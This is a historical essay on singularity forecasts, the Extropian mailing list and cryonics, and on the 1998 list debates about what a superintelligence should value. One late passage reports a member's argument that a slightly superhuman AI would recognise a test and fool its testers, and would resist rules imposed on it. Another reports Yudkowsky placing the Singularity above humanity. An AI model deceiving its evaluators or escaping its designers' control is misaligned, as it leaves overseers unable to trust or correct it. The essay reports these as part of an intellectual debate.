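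Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from a calculation about computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that imitating one human brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so imitating ten billion would take 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power to imitate one brain by about 2020, and all ten billion by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it could buy a billion of these $1,000 machines, so each year's purchases would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. He judged that change profound enough to be called a singularity.

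Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months over 25 years. At one doubling a year, the date would move from 2045 to 2053, and at one every two years, to 2086. Kurzweil could defend 2045 because he thought the doubling time was shrinking. He acknowledged that his curve never becomes infinite, and 2045 is when he thought the numbers would be overwhelming.

In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence. He expected tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain to link people's neurons to computers, with most of their thinking eventually taking place in the artificial part. This partly explains why he was more cheerful than Vinge, since people who have merged with machines have less reason to fear them.

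Muehlhauser found that Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) did not mention the dangers of AI, and that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) discussed them only briefly, in an imaginary conversation with a reader. The reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for the sake of greater minds, and Kurzweil replies, "Yeah, basically."

Kurzweil discussed the dangers at much greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which has a long chapter on the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. It covers engineered viruses, runaway replicators and hostile AI. He wanted governments to spend more on defences, and he supported giving up certain narrow lines of work but not whole technologies. For AI, however, he admitted that no purely technical defence would work, because a greater intelligence would find a way round measures devised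 by a lesser one. He relied instead on open markets and gradual progress to keep the technology close to human values. This is a weak answer, because being able to reject products they dislike gives customers little protection from a machine that can outwit them.

### The dated forecasts

In the summary of his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the main text, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without such a machine, but 2030 has not yet passed.

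| Forecast | Made | Due | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a $10 million supercomputer does 10¹³ calculations a second | 1988 | before 2010 | Met in 2003 |
| Moravec: a $1,000 personal computer does the same | 1988 | 2030 | Met early, on arithmetic speed |
| Moravec: robots with human intelligence are common | 1988 | about 2038 | Open |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence exist | 1993 | 2023 | Missed |
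| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: a $1,000 computer matches the brain | 1999 | 2019 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes a demanding Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

In the hardware rows, Moravec's prediction succeeds and Kurzweil's fails mainly because their estimates of the brain's speed differed by a factor of 2,000. Moravec's estimate was about 10¹³ calculations a second. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer out of Apple desktop machines that ran at about that speed and cost a little over $5 million. In 2020 Nvidia released a $699 graphics card that did about 3 × 10¹³, ten years ahead of Moravec's date for a personal computer. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate was 2 × 10¹⁶, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, at 200 calculations a second per connection. By that standard,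 $1,000 worth of the Nvidia cards was still several hundred times too slow.

Kurzweil also made well over a hundred smaller forecasts, and people have scored them very differently. By his own count, reported in Wikipedia (2018), 89 of 108 predictions (82 per cent) were entirely correct by the end of 2009. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they were likely to come true within a few years, and including these raises the score to 94 per cent. Of the remaining six, he judged three partly right, two about ten years early and one, which he said was a joke, wrong.

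Outside assessors were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 and found more than half of them strongly wrong. An earlier assessment of his predictions for 2009 had found about as many right as wrong. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu scores a number of well-known futurists. He gives Kurzweil an accuracy of 7 per cent and reports that every forecaster in his independently chosen set had a poor record.

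Scores differ partly because people disagree about how to treat a forecast that comes true late. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would be forming relationships with automated personalities and using them as companions and teachers. That was a stretch in 2019 but is ordinary now, so he scores better with people who give credit for direction than with those who hold him to the date. Other forecasts were wrong on any reading, such as his claim that most text in 2009 would be dictated to a computer. Getting half of many specific ten-year forecasts right is a respectable result, and the volunteers' organiser called it "pretty good". But the results were worse for twenty-year forecasts, and in 2005 Kurzweil placed the singularity forty years away.

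The Extropians also made forecasts. In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when there would be "asteroid eaters", machines that reproduce themselves by consuming asteroids. Thirty-one years later, neither exists. Indefinite lifespans depend on biology and asteroid eaters on heavy engineering in space, and both fields have progressed much more slowly than computing. Molecular nanotechnology, which was supposed to speed up both, has not arrived.

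List members also tried extrapolating the trend in the forecasts. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, estimated that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year closer every year. If this continued, the expected date and the current date would coincide in about 2008. He found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta". Hal Finney replied that in his experience the singularity always stayed twenty to thirty years away, and this was still true in 2008.

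### What would count as human-level?

Kurzweil tied his 2029 forecast to a fairly exact test in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by then. Each judge converses by text with each candidate for two hours and tries to tell the machine from the people. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published an experiment in 2025 in which judges had only five minutes and took one language model for the human 73 per cent of the time. Short conversation is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for machines, but two hours with a determined judge is a much harder test.

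Passing for human in conversation is also different from being able to do the whole range of human intellectual work. An AI that can do the latter is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though people disagree about what qualifies. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed that it was.

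Expert forecasts differ just as widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave median dates for AGI of 2050 from experts and 2047 from forecasters with outstanding records, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI requires the AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general system.

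If the Metaculus forecast is right, Kurzweil's 2029 would be close and Vinge's 2030 slightly early, since his prediction was for a machine that surpasses people. Both men would be about twenty years too early by the estimate of the institute's experts, whose date is 24 years away and so fits Finney's rule. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to give the earlier dates more weight than the panel did.

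### Do the curves continue?

Many exponential trends have stopped. Aircraft speeds rose rapidly in the first half of the 20th century, but airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. In *PREDICTION*, Sullivan (1996) warned the Extropians about naive extrapolation and pointed out that even Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not kept to one rate. The original doubling time was twelve months, but people had since begun quoting eighteen.

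Kurzweil answered that a new technology takes over. Recent history gives him some support. The clock speed of processors stalled in about 2005, and manufacturers turned to chips that do many calculations at once, which are now the main hardware for AI. But finding each replacement has come to require much more research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for runaway self-improvement rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Harris explains in a summary of the paper that engineers have kept Moore's law going only by vastly increasing their research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

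The usual reply is that AI could supply the researchers. A company can copy a program that does research as often as it has computers to run it, so the effort could grow along with the difficulty. Whether this produces an explosion depends on the strength of the feedback. Let *x* stand for the ability of AI systems, starting at 2:

- If *x* grows at a rate equal to *x*, it doubles at fixed intervals for ever. This is ordinary exponential growth.
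- If it grows at a rate of *x* ln *x*, each doubling comes sooner than the last, but *x* is still finite on every date.
- If it grows at a rate of *x*², it becomes infinite after half a unit of time.

Only the *x*² curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent models borrowed from economics suggested, and that researchers have neglected the middle kind of growth, which includes Kurzweil's own curve. The paper also emphasizes how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. A fast AI designer would still have to wait months for a new model to train, much as Drexler's automated engineers would have to wait for slow experiments.

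Another objection is that powerful hardware does not provide a mind. Vinge took this seriously and cited the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argued against thinking machines. He also described a 1992 workshop at which computer scientists tried to compare existing machines with the brain. A minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people had assumed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if they were right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate increasingly complex chip design, and nothing would ever "wake up".

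Hardware did not level off, and the abilities came by a route that few had expected. Kurzweil thought that scientists would scan the brain, work out how each region operates and copy it in software by the mid-2020s. Researchers instead trained very large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first understanding how the brain or the finished network works. This is good evidence that computing power can produce abilities before researchers understand how they work, as Moravec and Kurzweil had hoped. It does not refute Searle's objection that a program could behave perfectly and still understand nothing, but the forecasts in the table are about what machines can do.

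More accepts that AI will be powerful but doubts that the change will be sudden. In two 2025 essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* (June) and *The Non-Singular Singularity* (August), he argues that companies, laws and habits will slow things down, and that the result will be a surge of progress rather than a vertical leap. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. A superintelligence would likewise have to operate in an economy full of old equipment and cautious people. He also questions whether a human-level AI would quickly become a far greater one, since thinking faster is not the same as solving harder problems. More had already disputed Vinge's timing in 1998, and Yudkowsky replied then that More underestimated how different from humans an AI would be. A machine that could design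 and run its own factories would not need to wait for people to reorganise the old ones.

A reader of the 2025 essays offered figures suggesting that progress has slowed. American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1 per cent a year), but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7 per cent a year). If technology were accelerating towards a singularity, growth should have been faster in the later period. Someone, apparently More himself, conceded in reply that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential, but noted that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, more like water freezing than a rising curve. This defends Vinge's prediction, which required only the arrival of a superhuman mind, but does not help Kurzweil much, because he used the smooth curve as his evidence.

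Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes of this kind are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technology rather than about the machines. That fits the argument over productivity, in which both sides accept the same figures. But some people have changed their minds after seeing recent AI. The host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, who met More through the Extropians list in the late 1990s, used to find the movement's timelines unrealistic. He says recent AI has made him far more optimistic about rapid progress.

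## What did the Alcor and Extropian communities discuss, and who took part?

Members of Alcor had a more personal interest in Drexler's machines than most of his readers did, because they had signed up for cryonics, many of them to preserve only the head. Fred and Linda Chamberlain had founded the organisation in California in 1972, and for decades afterwards nobody could freeze a human brain without badly damaging it. Ice forms between the cells, draws water out of them and leaves them shrunken in concentrated salt. The chemicals that limit the ice are toxic, and large organs tend to crack at very low temperatures. Members who preserved only the head would also need a new body. Doctors could not repair the damage or provide a new body, so members needed some reason to think that this would become possible.

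Cryonicists had speculated about repair before they heard of assemblers. In 1977 Mike Darwin, later Alcor's president, suggested modifying white blood cells to enter frozen tissue and mend it. Drexler proposed machines instead. *Cryonics* printed his Lake Tahoe talk in the winter before *Engines of Creation* came out, so Alcor's members could read about cell repair machines before the general public.

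### Merkle and the repair of the brain

Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, made the most detailed case for repair. *Cryonics* published his article "The Molecular Repair of the Brain" in two parts in 1994.

Doctors declare somebody dead when the heart or brain has stopped and they cannot restart it, so the boundary moves as medicine improves. Merkle wanted a fixed boundary, which he called information-theoretic death. A person has died in this sense only when the structures that hold memory and personality are so scrambled that no technology could ever make it possible to work out what they were. He compared a patient to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but a skilled technician may still be able to recover the data from its disk, whereas melting the disk would destroy the data permanently.

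On this view, repair is partly a problem of inference. Machines would take the frozen brain apart piece by piece and record where its molecules were. A computer would infer the healthy arrangement from the damaged one, and the machines would then rebuild the brain to match. The patient would stay frozen throughout, so the work could take years.

This appealed to Merkle, a cryptographer, probably because codebreakers can recover messages that look like noise. Scrambling a message does not erase it. Merkle could argue that the laws of physics allow the repair, given assemblers and enormous computers, but he could not settle by calculation whether freezing scrambles a memory or erases it. Nobody knew how finely the brain stores a memory, or how much of that detail survives an hour without oxygen followed by freezing.

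There is also a philosophical worry about whether the person who wakes up would be the patient or only a very good replica. Max More wrote his doctoral dissertation on such questions, including what death is and what continues in a person who changes greatly over time.

### From British cryonics to *Extropy*

More was born Max O'Connor in Bristol in 1964. He joined Alcor in 1986, while he was a student at Oxford, and helped set up Mizar Limited, the first cryonics organisation in Europe, which later became Alcor UK. In 1987 he moved to Los Angeles to study for his doctorate. The next year he and Tom Bell launched the magazine *Extropy*, which they first subtitled "Vaccine for Future Shock" and later "The Journal of Transhumanist Thought". They later founded the Extropy Institute. More stayed involved in cryonics and ran Alcor from 2010 to 2020.

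Deku-shrub, a member of the web forum LessWrong, gathered most of the magazine's issues from 1988 to 1996 after the institute's website fell into disrepair. The issues include articles on transhumanism, libertarianism, ways to augment the brain, and decentralised payment systems. Yudkowsky wrote for the magazine about AI, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about what Deku-shrub calls "radical economics". CryptoCoinsNews, a site for cryptocurrency enthusiasts, jokingly but fairly accurately sums up the magazine's early aims as "escaping death and taxes".

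Most outsiders who read about this circle in its early years did so in Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990). Regis visited people who wanted to freeze themselves, colonise space, copy their minds into robots or rebuild the world from atoms, and he found that many of them knew each other. He also tells the story of Dora Kent, whose head Alcor froze in 1987. The county coroner wanted to autopsy the head to find out whether she had been dead when the procedure began, and Alcor's members hid it.

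Regis called the general mood "hubristic mania", but he clearly liked these people and let them explain their reasoning. He presented them as brilliant eccentrics whose plans might just work. A reader might have found them foolish or thrilling, but the book gave little reason to think them dangerous. Regis also profiled the Extropians for *Wired* in October 1994.

### The principles and their politics

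The movement took its name from "extropy", a word that Tom Bell coined in 1988 as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More defined it as a system's intelligence, order, vitality, and capacity and drive to improve. In the early 1990s he listed five principles:

- **Boundless expansion** meant that people should accept no permanent limit on lifespan, intelligence or territory.
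- **Self-transformation** meant that they should improve themselves, by effort and by technology.
- **Dynamic optimism** was a habit of expecting success and acting to bring it about.
- **Intelligent technology** meant that they should use science to get past natural limits.
- **Spontaneous order** meant that they should prefer arrangements that emerge from free choices, as prices do in a market, to plans imposed from above.

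The last of these principles, "spontaneous order", made the movement political. Friedrich Hayek and other free-market economists had made the phrase familiar, and many Extropians were libertarians who distrusted any central authority. Max More softened the political element over time. By the late 1990s he had replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" and added rational thinking and self-direction to his list. He also wrote that the principles did not commit anybody to particular beliefs, technologies or policies.

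The libertarian reputation lasted longer than the wording. In a blog exchange headed *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), one participant agreed with a critic that "libertarian/Randian ideologues are frustrating and prevalent" among transhumanists. The participant did not share that ideology but found Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first convincing.

### The mailing list

The Extropians' mailing list began in 1991. At first it was open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else. Members often quoted each sentence they disputed and replied beneath it. They gave odds on their predictions and sometimes conceded a point in public. They often discussed cryonics and uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. In 1997 and 1998 they argued at length about defence against hostile nanotechnology.

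The surviving archive from 1996 to 2003 contains about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people, or roughly 45 a day. The list then moved to a new server, where it continues as extropy-chat.

| Person | Occupation in the late 1990s | Part in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Economist | Ran the 1998 symposium on Vinge and posted throughout it |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | Commented in the symposium and argued about the values of AI |
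| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught programmer | Posted at length on AI that could improve itself |
| Hal Finney | Programmer | Posted often, on AI, nanotechnology and cryonics |
| Anders Sandberg | Doctoral student in Sweden | Commented in the symposium and posted on the singularity |
| Wei Dai | Cryptography programmer | Took part in the list and later put a copy of the archive online |
| Nick Szabo | Computer scientist | Contributed to the 1995 forecasts, but not to the symposium |

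Finney, Dai and Szabo later became known for their work on digital money. Lists of prominent Extropians often include Drexler and Minsky. Hanson invited both of them to the symposium, along with Moravec, but none of the three sent a comment, and the invitations aren't evidence that they read the mailing list. Even Vinge, the subject of the debate, sent his messages to the mailing list through Hanson.

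The early messages are the largest gap in the record. In June 1999 a member named Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky that nobody had archived the first years. Yudkowsky, who had thought the list began in 1996, was appalled and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, because he had kept practically all of the messages himself and thought at least two other people had too. The messages have still stayed private. Luke Muehlhauser, who collected the posts he could find from 1998 onwards, said subscribers had agreed to keep the earlier ones private, so publishing them would require permission from everyone involved. Dai then noticed that the collection also included posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why those were supposed to be secret.

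The rule already puzzled members in 1996. *History/archive of list*, a message from that August, speculates that somebody had once tried to sell the archive on an early online information market, and asks anyone who knew the story to share it. A public archive was already on the web by then.

Historians therefore cannot trace who first raised an idea on the list between 1991 and 1996, when its members would have first reacted to Vinge's essay. The archive also lacks private emails, conversations at parties and conferences, and any trace of people who read the list but never posted. It is good evidence of what members argued in public, but much weaker evidence of what persuaded them.

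Some of their posts were draft material for later work. In *FAQ*, posted on 4 August 1998, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as covering wisdom and social skills as well as science. He left open whether such a mind would run on a computer, a network or an augmented human brain, and whether it would be conscious.

### Hanson's symposium on Vinge

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that thousands of conversations about the singularity had taken place by 1998, but they wandered so widely that no one idea was properly tested. He tried to fix this by having everyone discuss Vinge's version. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered each of them, and from 6 to 20 September the discussion moved to the Extropians list, where anyone could join.

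The commenters were Hanson, Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the writer Damien Broderick, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and four regulars on the list: Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. I. J. Good was also invited but did not comment.

The commenters' objections surprised Vinge. Ordinary audiences usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. Hardly any of the commenters did, but many rejected his claim that the world would be unknowable after such a machine was built. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. People can, he said, so they should be able to follow a good explanation of a greater mind, as they have followed explanations of quantum computers. Nielsen pointed out that a superintelligence would still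 be subject to mathematics and physics. It could not signal faster than light, for example, and computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution on any known kind of computer.

Bostrom separated three claims about the singularity: that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what follows. He accepted that the first two might be true without the third. He added that if prediction were impossible, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't foresee the effects of anything they did. He thought people could predict a good deal by asking what the superintelligence would value, because it would have the power to rearrange the world to fit those values. It was possible, in his view, for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of turning the matter of the universe into park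 benches, but he found it "hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build" such a mind. He thought somebody could build one by accident only by making a serious mistake.

Bostrom also expected AI and nanotechnology each to lead fairly soon to the other, but he thought a superintelligence might transform the world quickly even without assemblers. If assemblers came first, human engineers would still have to design every complicated product, which would take years. This is an early sign that he was coming to see AI as the more important technology.

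Vinge still leaned towards unknowability, but he found Hanson's "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. He imagined a creature whose conscious self was not much deeper than a person's, but which drew on extraordinary intuition.

He also described how his forecast might fail, in a scenario he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Software's usefulness would grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. If computers went from a thousand units of power to a million, software would become only twice as effective, since the logarithm goes from three to six. Engineers would keep trying and failing to build larger systems. He would bet on this scenario if programmers went on writing every step of a program deliberately. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that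 in ten or fifteen years the best systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms. Large neural networks, which programmers train instead of writing out step by step, are a good example of such approaches.

They also discussed the danger, though it was not the main subject. Sandberg argued that no small group was likely to get far ahead of everyone else, since new technologies spread quickly and any large project needs many kinds of specialist. Vinge replied with a story about two states racing to build a superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for ever. In the final hours both would take great risks, and he thought this could be "a real extinction event".

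### How fast?

Hanson's own comment was about how fast intelligence could grow. Anyone who imagines an engineer making herself one per cent smarter, then using the extra intelligence to do it again, assumes that the task stays equally hard. Hanson thought it would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Students, for example, learn the most useful ideas early, and each further year of school adds less. He also argued that a faster mind gives the economy a one-time boost. If an invention halves the cost of designing things, output jumps once but need not grow any faster afterwards.

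On the list, Hanson criticized a passage by Yudkowsky, though he called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In Yudkowsky's scenario, computers as intelligent as people work on making themselves faster. Each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the one before, so their power becomes infinite within a few years. Hanson replied that if more thinking meant faster doubling, there should already be signs of it. The world's population had tripled since 1930 and the number of people working on computer hardware had grown enormously, yet the doubling time had not shrunk to match.

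Yudkowsky answered that the passage only illustrated positive feedback, and that his real case rested on machines that think better, not just faster. He also wrote that with a brain's worth of computing power and something like the Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman AI within five years. He said he believed in the singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it," which does not answer Hanson's objection.

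Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whose idea they were discussing. Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his own claims, and told Yudkowsky that debates of this kind kept turning into a list of possibilities. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy, and that a coherent analysis supporting Vinge's vision should count even if it came from somebody else. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson accepted that superhuman AI might well appear eventually. He called it "a radical claim few people endorse" to say that it would appear within a few decades and then transform itself within a few years.

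On 16 September Vinge told the list he was claiming only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past progress. Asked to bet, he ranked a sudden leap through large networks of small processors as most likely, and no singularity as second. Hanson conceded, "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to test, and now thought "singularity" meant only that big changes would follow superhumans. Two days later, in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked why, if so many experts believed in a very fast singularity, he could find no coherent analysis of it in any edited publication.

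Yudkowsky wrote a comic summary of the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it, the economist sees the singularity as something that obeys the laws of economics, the nanotechnologist sees it as control over matter, and Yudkowsky himself sees it as the triumph of intelligence. Each has an amateur's grasp of the other fields and trusts his own most. The summary ends with the words "And they are still debating". *The Transhumanist Reader* printed the symposium as a chapter in 2013. The catalogue entry for the chapter, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), lists eight of the thirteen commenters, not including Yudkowsky.

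### More, Yudkowsky and "Coding a Transhuman AI"

Max More, the founder of the Extropian movement, did not believe in a sudden singularity. He was sure that people would build human-level AI, but he questioned two later steps in the usual argument.

He wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI. Millions of human-level minds already exist, he argued, and the cognitive scientists among them have not made anyone much smarter. He saw no reason for an AI to do better merely because it was an AI. A faster AI would get more thinking done, but so can a research community that divides up the work. He also doubted that a superintelligence would change the world in days, because it would have to work with much slower people and companies, an argument he repeated in 2025.

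Yudkowsky thought More's first doubt was the best objection anybody had raised. While trying to answer it, he began to list every property of a self-improving AI that would affect how fast it improved, and at about three in the morning he realised that he was writing a separate work. He announced it to the list on 7 September in the post *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), when it was half finished and already 210 kilobytes long, and credited More with provoking it. About an hour later, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a shorter companion, *Singularity Analysis*, which opened with a reply to More and Hanson. The introduction to *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) called the contents "a series of educated guesses".

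Yudkowsky's new work was a design for what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a person but can understand and rewrite its own code. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) summarised his answer to More, arguing that a human brain can learn but cannot redesign its own architecture, so the failure of human scientists to upgrade themselves shows little about a mind that can redesign itself. The AI would also combine human-style thinking with the speed and accuracy of ordinary software. By the time it could do everything a person can do, it would already program better than people.

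Yudkowsky then considered when the AI might get stuck. If the first crude version needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, and then learned to run as efficiently as a brain, its old level of thought would take up only one per cent of the hardware. It could use the rest to become far more intelligent. But if the programmers were very efficient from the start, and the AI reached human level on a tenth of a brain's power, it would have little waste to eliminate and might stay at that level for years. He thought it would take ten years at most to break through.

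Despite its confident tone, this partly concedes More's point, because whether the AI leaps or waits depends on how much computing power the first version needs, which nobody knew in 1998. In reply to More's second doubt, Yudkowsky said he expected the AI to become clever enough to create "rapid infrastructure", which mostly meant nanotechnology, and he relied on Drexler's physics for the claim that this was feasible. The fast AI scenario therefore still needed assemblers at this point. More had allowed for this possibility when he said that physical change would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics came first.

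In June 1999 a list member asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building the AI. He replied that it was his life's goal, but that he first had to make sure there was an internet that could run it and enough programmers who could write it.

### What should a superintelligence want?

In his symposium comment, Yudkowsky warned readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He hoped the two would not conflict, but he would side with the Singularity if they did. Vinge admitted to "great emotional resonance" with the piece and said this was a reason for him to be careful. He noted that many successful ideologies have told people that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true.

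Yudkowsky did not know what is ultimately good, but he argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding out and at acting on the answer. He concluded that creating one would be a step towards the good, whatever that turned out to be. He admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality is only a matter of human preference.

Bostrom challenged this on the list that December, when he was twenty-five and Yudkowsky nineteen. He first disputed the premise that nobody knows what is objectively moral, saying that everybody on the list probably knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant absolute knowledge, and that he had never seen a rational debate between people who were absolutely certain.

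Bostrom then made a more damaging objection, that very intelligent people can be very wicked, so a superintelligence might recognise what is right and not care. He wanted designers to build in strong moral motives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" in his reply of 6 December. He argued that a small error in defining "human" might leave people alive for ever but unable to change or even end their boredom, and said he would prefer a quick death. He thought designers should have the AI look for correct answers rather than a particular set of answers. He also compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert.

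Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that he wanted to climb aboard while the truck was still slow and get into the driver's seat. He argued that a superintelligence would be able to work out what its designers had meant by their moral rules, so they had to choose good rules and make it want to follow them. As a safeguard, they could let people overrule the rules by democratic vote. He replied "Then possibly we're fucked" to the question of what would happen if they got it wrong. He also argued that an AI should spare people even on Yudkowsky's view. If human life turned out to have great moral value, an AI that had destroyed it would have done something monstrous, and sparing people as a precaution would require little sacrifice.

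John Clark, another member, thought that nobody could keep control of a mind vastly more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom replied that designers should choose the AI's values so that it would not want to hurt anyone, instead of trying to coerce it. He argued that "if nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police."

Bostrom made the stronger case about motives, because Yudkowsky never explained why a mind that knew the right answer would act on it. Yudkowsky was more convincing about mistakes, since Bostrom relied on the AI to understand what people meant and want to do it, but had no method for giving it that desire. Bostrom said he hoped to write a paper over Christmas about control. His later paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also argues that designers must give a superintelligence "human-friendly motivations".

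Hanson suggested testing AIs by creating many of them, watching how they treated one another in a closed environment, and releasing only those that behaved well. On 9 December, list member Billy Brown (1998) objected that even a slightly superhuman AI would realise what was happening and fool its testers.

### A mind or a tool?

Brown agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could impose lasting rules on a program that rewrites itself. Brown called such attempts mind control and asked how the AI would react when it noticed them. But he drew a different conclusion from Yudkowsky, asking on 7 December why anybody should build a seed AI at all, when it was such an "*extremely* dangerous undertaking" (Brown, 1998).

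He instead proposed a tool that would have one goal at a time and stop when it reached that goal. It would have no module for thinking about its own thoughts. It could write other programs but not change its own code while running. People could use it to solve problems, and even to design better AI, without creating a new kind of being.

Yudkowsky (1998) doubted that anyone could remove those features and still have something useful. A program that solves hard problems has to break its goal into smaller ones, and it may then acquire goals that nobody wrote down. It also has to observe itself to learn which of its methods work. He said that Eurisko, Lenat's program, for example, would "collapse in a heap" without its ability to watch and improve itself. More generally, he argued that there is a tradeoff between usefulness and predictability. He showed that a safe and useful tool would be harder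 to build than Brown supposed, but not that it was impossible.

When Brown asked about the reason for building a seed AI, Yudkowsky answered, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." He expected that if nuclear war did not kill everybody first, grey goo would do so a few years later. He would not try to slow nanotechnology down, because he thought that would only hand it to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a Texan company that hoped to build assemblers. So in 1998 he saw the danger of replicators as a reason to build superhuman AI as soon as possible.

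Brown (1998) replied that he had never found grey goo plausible. He argued that even a specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so human designers would progress in "baby steps" and no group would get far ahead. If he was right, there was no race against the nanotechnologists and no need to take such a risk with AI.

They also disagreed about power. Yudkowsky asked whether Brown really trusted people more than AIs. He could think of only three people he might trust, including himself, and he would trust an AI over any of them. Brown would not trust any single being with unlimited power. He preferred a large community of near equals who could restrain each other, which was consistent with the Extropian principle of spontaneous order. He knew his tools would not keep the world safe indefinitely, because somebody would eventually make a conscious one by accident. He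 hoped the decade or so before then would be long enough to connect parts of the AI to human minds, so that "our fate doesn't end up in the hands of one individual".

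## What did science fiction contribute, including Ben Bova's novels?

Many Extropians had read about nanomachines and thinking computers in novels before they argued about them on the mailing list. In a September 2001 exchange there about libertarian fiction, the novelist Stross apparently traced the group's politics partly to its founding members. He thought they were Americans who came largely from northern California's technology business and from the readers of hard science fiction, which tries to keep to known science.

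A novelist writing about self-replicating machines has to decide who owns them, who fears them, who would profit from a ban, and what happens when someone with access to them has a grudge. The novelist also has to show characters living with the technology on ordinary days. Freitas could calculate how much heat runaway replicators would give off without considering who had released them. Drexler had discussed accidents, sabotage and hostile states, but only in general terms.

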